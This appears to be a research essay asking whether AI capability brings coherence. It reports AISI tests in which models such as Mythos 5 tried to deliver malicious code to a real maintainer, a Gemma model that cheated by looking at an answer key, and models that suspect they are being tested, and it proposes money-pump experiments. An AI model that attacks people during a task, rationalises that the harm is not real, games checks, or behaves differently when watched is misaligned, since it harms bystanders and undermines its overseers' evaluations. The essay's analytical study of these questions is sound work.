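| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
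| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model's output included a statement that its tool results were fabricated.

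### Incoherence or steady pursuit of the task

This can be called incoherence because no single set of values seems to explain both the answers and the attacks. Mythos 5 changed its answers as the clarifications accumulated, but kept behaving the same way. The researchers suspect that training in good behavior may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, the model's values depend on whether it is answering a question or carrying out a task, and it does not hold one goal in every situation.

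On the other side, "this would harm a real person" is a statement of fact, not a preference. A burglar can agree that burglary is harmful and keep burgling without being inconsistent. Mythos 5 was very steady in its conduct. It kept looking for ways around obstacles, and when it gave up on an attack in the simulated challenges, it was usually for a reason like being unable to open an email account. This behavior is close to what Soares means by wanting.

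The section that told the model not to attack also supports this reading. It stopped 22 of 25 runs, while sixteen clarifications about who the maintainer was stopped none. A system that aims to finish its assigned task, and gives much more weight to its instructions than to bystanders, would behave in roughly this way. Järviniemi and colleagues also think the likely motive was to complete the task, though they say this is difficult to analyze.

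Perhaps the model made a mistake. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that AISI was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. In four separate incidents that Anthropic examined, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, so a false belief was easy to understand. Mythos 5 had much less reason for such a belief in the replays. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it found the date suspicious because the year was 2026, the year of its own release.

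The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random confusion should produce mistakes in both directions, so this consistent bias is nearly the opposite of the scatter that error-incoherence measures. When the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after each step of a run, it also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the run continued, although no new evidence justified the change.

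That is a kind of incoherence in the model's beliefs. Yudkowsky's standard covers probabilities as well as preferences, and the probability that a maintainer is real should not depend on whether the model needs to attack them. So the best description may be that Mythos 5 had incoherent beliefs that served a steady aim.

A smaller experiment raises the same difficulty. Jhaveri and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B looked at an answer key 38 percentage points more often after experimenters had kept rejecting its answers. Observers could conclude that frustration had changed the model's priorities, or that it was pursuing the right answer throughout and cheated once honest attempts had failed.

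The AISI incident is fairly good evidence against the view that capable models apply the same values in every situation. It is poor evidence against the view that they pursue their tasks consistently, and it is barely relevant to money pumps, because Mythos 5 did not lose anything it clearly wanted as a result of the attack.

A tester could change that by turning the gap into a money pump. In a simulation, the copy of the model answering questions could pay $50 from a project budget to lock the attack tools, and the copy doing the work could pay another $50 from the same budget to unlock them. If both paid, the model would have spent $100 to end up where it started, like the player who pays two pennies to move the Allais switch back and forth, and its behavior would be hard to describe as steady pursuit of anything. If the copy answering questions refused to pay, its judgment would have been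 only a statement of fact. A defender might object that two copies are two agents, so the tester should also run a version in which one copy faces both choices.

### A test that either side could lose

People can make most of these excuses because they argue about the rules after seeing the result. A fair test would settle the rules first. The entries in the table are examples, and the two sides might well prefer others.

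| What to fix in advance | Example |
|---|---|
| Capability marker | The model completes at least half of a set of messy engineering projects that take a skilled person a month |
| Sense of coherence | It does not knowingly complete a cycle of trades that leaves it where it began but poorer |
| Stakes | Each cycle costs 10% of the budget it needs for its project |
| Deadline | The first three models to reach the marker, or the end of 2029 |
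| Predictions | Each side gives a probability for every range of results |

If no model reaches the capability marker by the deadline, neither side wins, because the test would have measured only how fast AI was improving. The projects that measure capability must also be separate from the trades that test coherence. Otherwise, a model that lost its budget on circular trades would fail its projects and be counted as not capable enough.

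Suppose the testers run 300 independent trials and the model never completes a cycle. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9% when p is 1% and lower when p is higher. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. With 25 trials and no completed cycles, they could say only that it is below about 11%.

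If the model completed a cycle in 60 of the 300 trials, the measured rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15.5% to 24.5%, so a defender of the claim could not attribute the result to chance.

These numbers hold only if the trials are independent. Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 300 runs of the AISI challenges, but those runs were three attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and a model that behaves well once in a scenario will probably do so again. If the correlation between attempts at the same scenario were 0.5 (an invented figure), the 300 runs would be equivalent to 300 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 150 independent ones, and the upper limit would be about 2%.

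An average can also hide a predictable weakness. If a model failed in 3 of 300 trials, the testers should repeat those three scenarios many times. If the model failed every time in one of them, that failure would be predictable, even though the overall failure rate was 1%.

The predictions should cover uncertain results as well as clear ones. Suppose the defenders and a rival who thinks capability brings no coherence give these invented probabilities:

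| Cycles completed in 300 trials | Defenders | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 60% | 10% |
| 6 to 29 | 30% | 30% |
| 30 or more | 10% | 60% |

If there are 60 cycles, someone who began 80% sure that the defenders were right should end at (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6), or 40%. If there are none, the same person should end at 96%. A result of 15 should not change anyone's confidence, because both sides gave it the same probability. Defenders who found these terms too harsh could put more probability on the last row, but finding no cycles would then raise confidence in their claim by less.

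The model must not recognize the test. In just 2% of its runs, Mythos 5 considered whether the security challenge was really a test of its alignment. Newer Anthropic models suspected this much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether those models behaved better because they were better aligned or realized what was being tested. Similarly, a model might refuse circular trades only when they looked like a test. The testers should hide the trades in real work and record how often the model suspects a test.

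A test of the claim should also include weaker models, because the claim is that AI becomes coherent *only* at higher capability. If weaker models never completed a losing cycle of trades, the fact that the strong model didn't either would not show that capability made a difference. The weaker models should do the same variety of work as the strong one, because a simple trading program can refuse every losing cycle and be unable to do anything else.

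### What would count against the rival view

People who hold that capability brings no coherence should also say what observations would count against their view. *Utility Engineering* already provides some evidence against it, since larger models in that study had fewer circular preferences. Supporters of the view can reply that the larger models were better at imitating people, or that developers had trained them to be consistent.

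To rule out both replies, researchers could take several sizes of one model, give them all the same later training with no consistency exercises, and offer them unfamiliar trades. Suppose the small model completed a cycle in 60 of 300 independent trials (20%) and the large one in 15 of 300 (5%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop would be about 10 to 20 percentage points. A drop in one family of models might be peculiar to that family, but the same pattern in four or five families would be very hard to reconcile with the rival view.

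Better-than-human consistency would be even stronger evidence. If more capable models stopped making the usual human mistakes on the Allais gambles, with new prizes and odds and without training on such problems, imitation could not easily explain it. The models might still have learned to avoid these mistakes by reading about the Allais paradox, so the test should include mistakes that people make but have not yet written about.

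The planted circular preference could also count against the rival claim that capability has nothing to do with coherence. If that claim is right, general training should weaken the preference only about as much as ordinary forgetting would. Researchers can estimate the forgetting by planting a harmless habit of the same strength, such as a preference for one brand of pen. If the circular preference disappeared much sooner than the pen preference, something in the training would be removing wasteful preferences.

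To refute the stronger claim that AI stays visibly incoherent at every level of capability, testers would need to find one highly capable model that showed no exploitable cycle in its preferences, kept its priorities across unrelated projects and repaired its own inconsistencies when it found them. Anyone defending the claim should have to say in advance how many trials would be enough, because they might otherwise answer that the testers had not looked hard enough.
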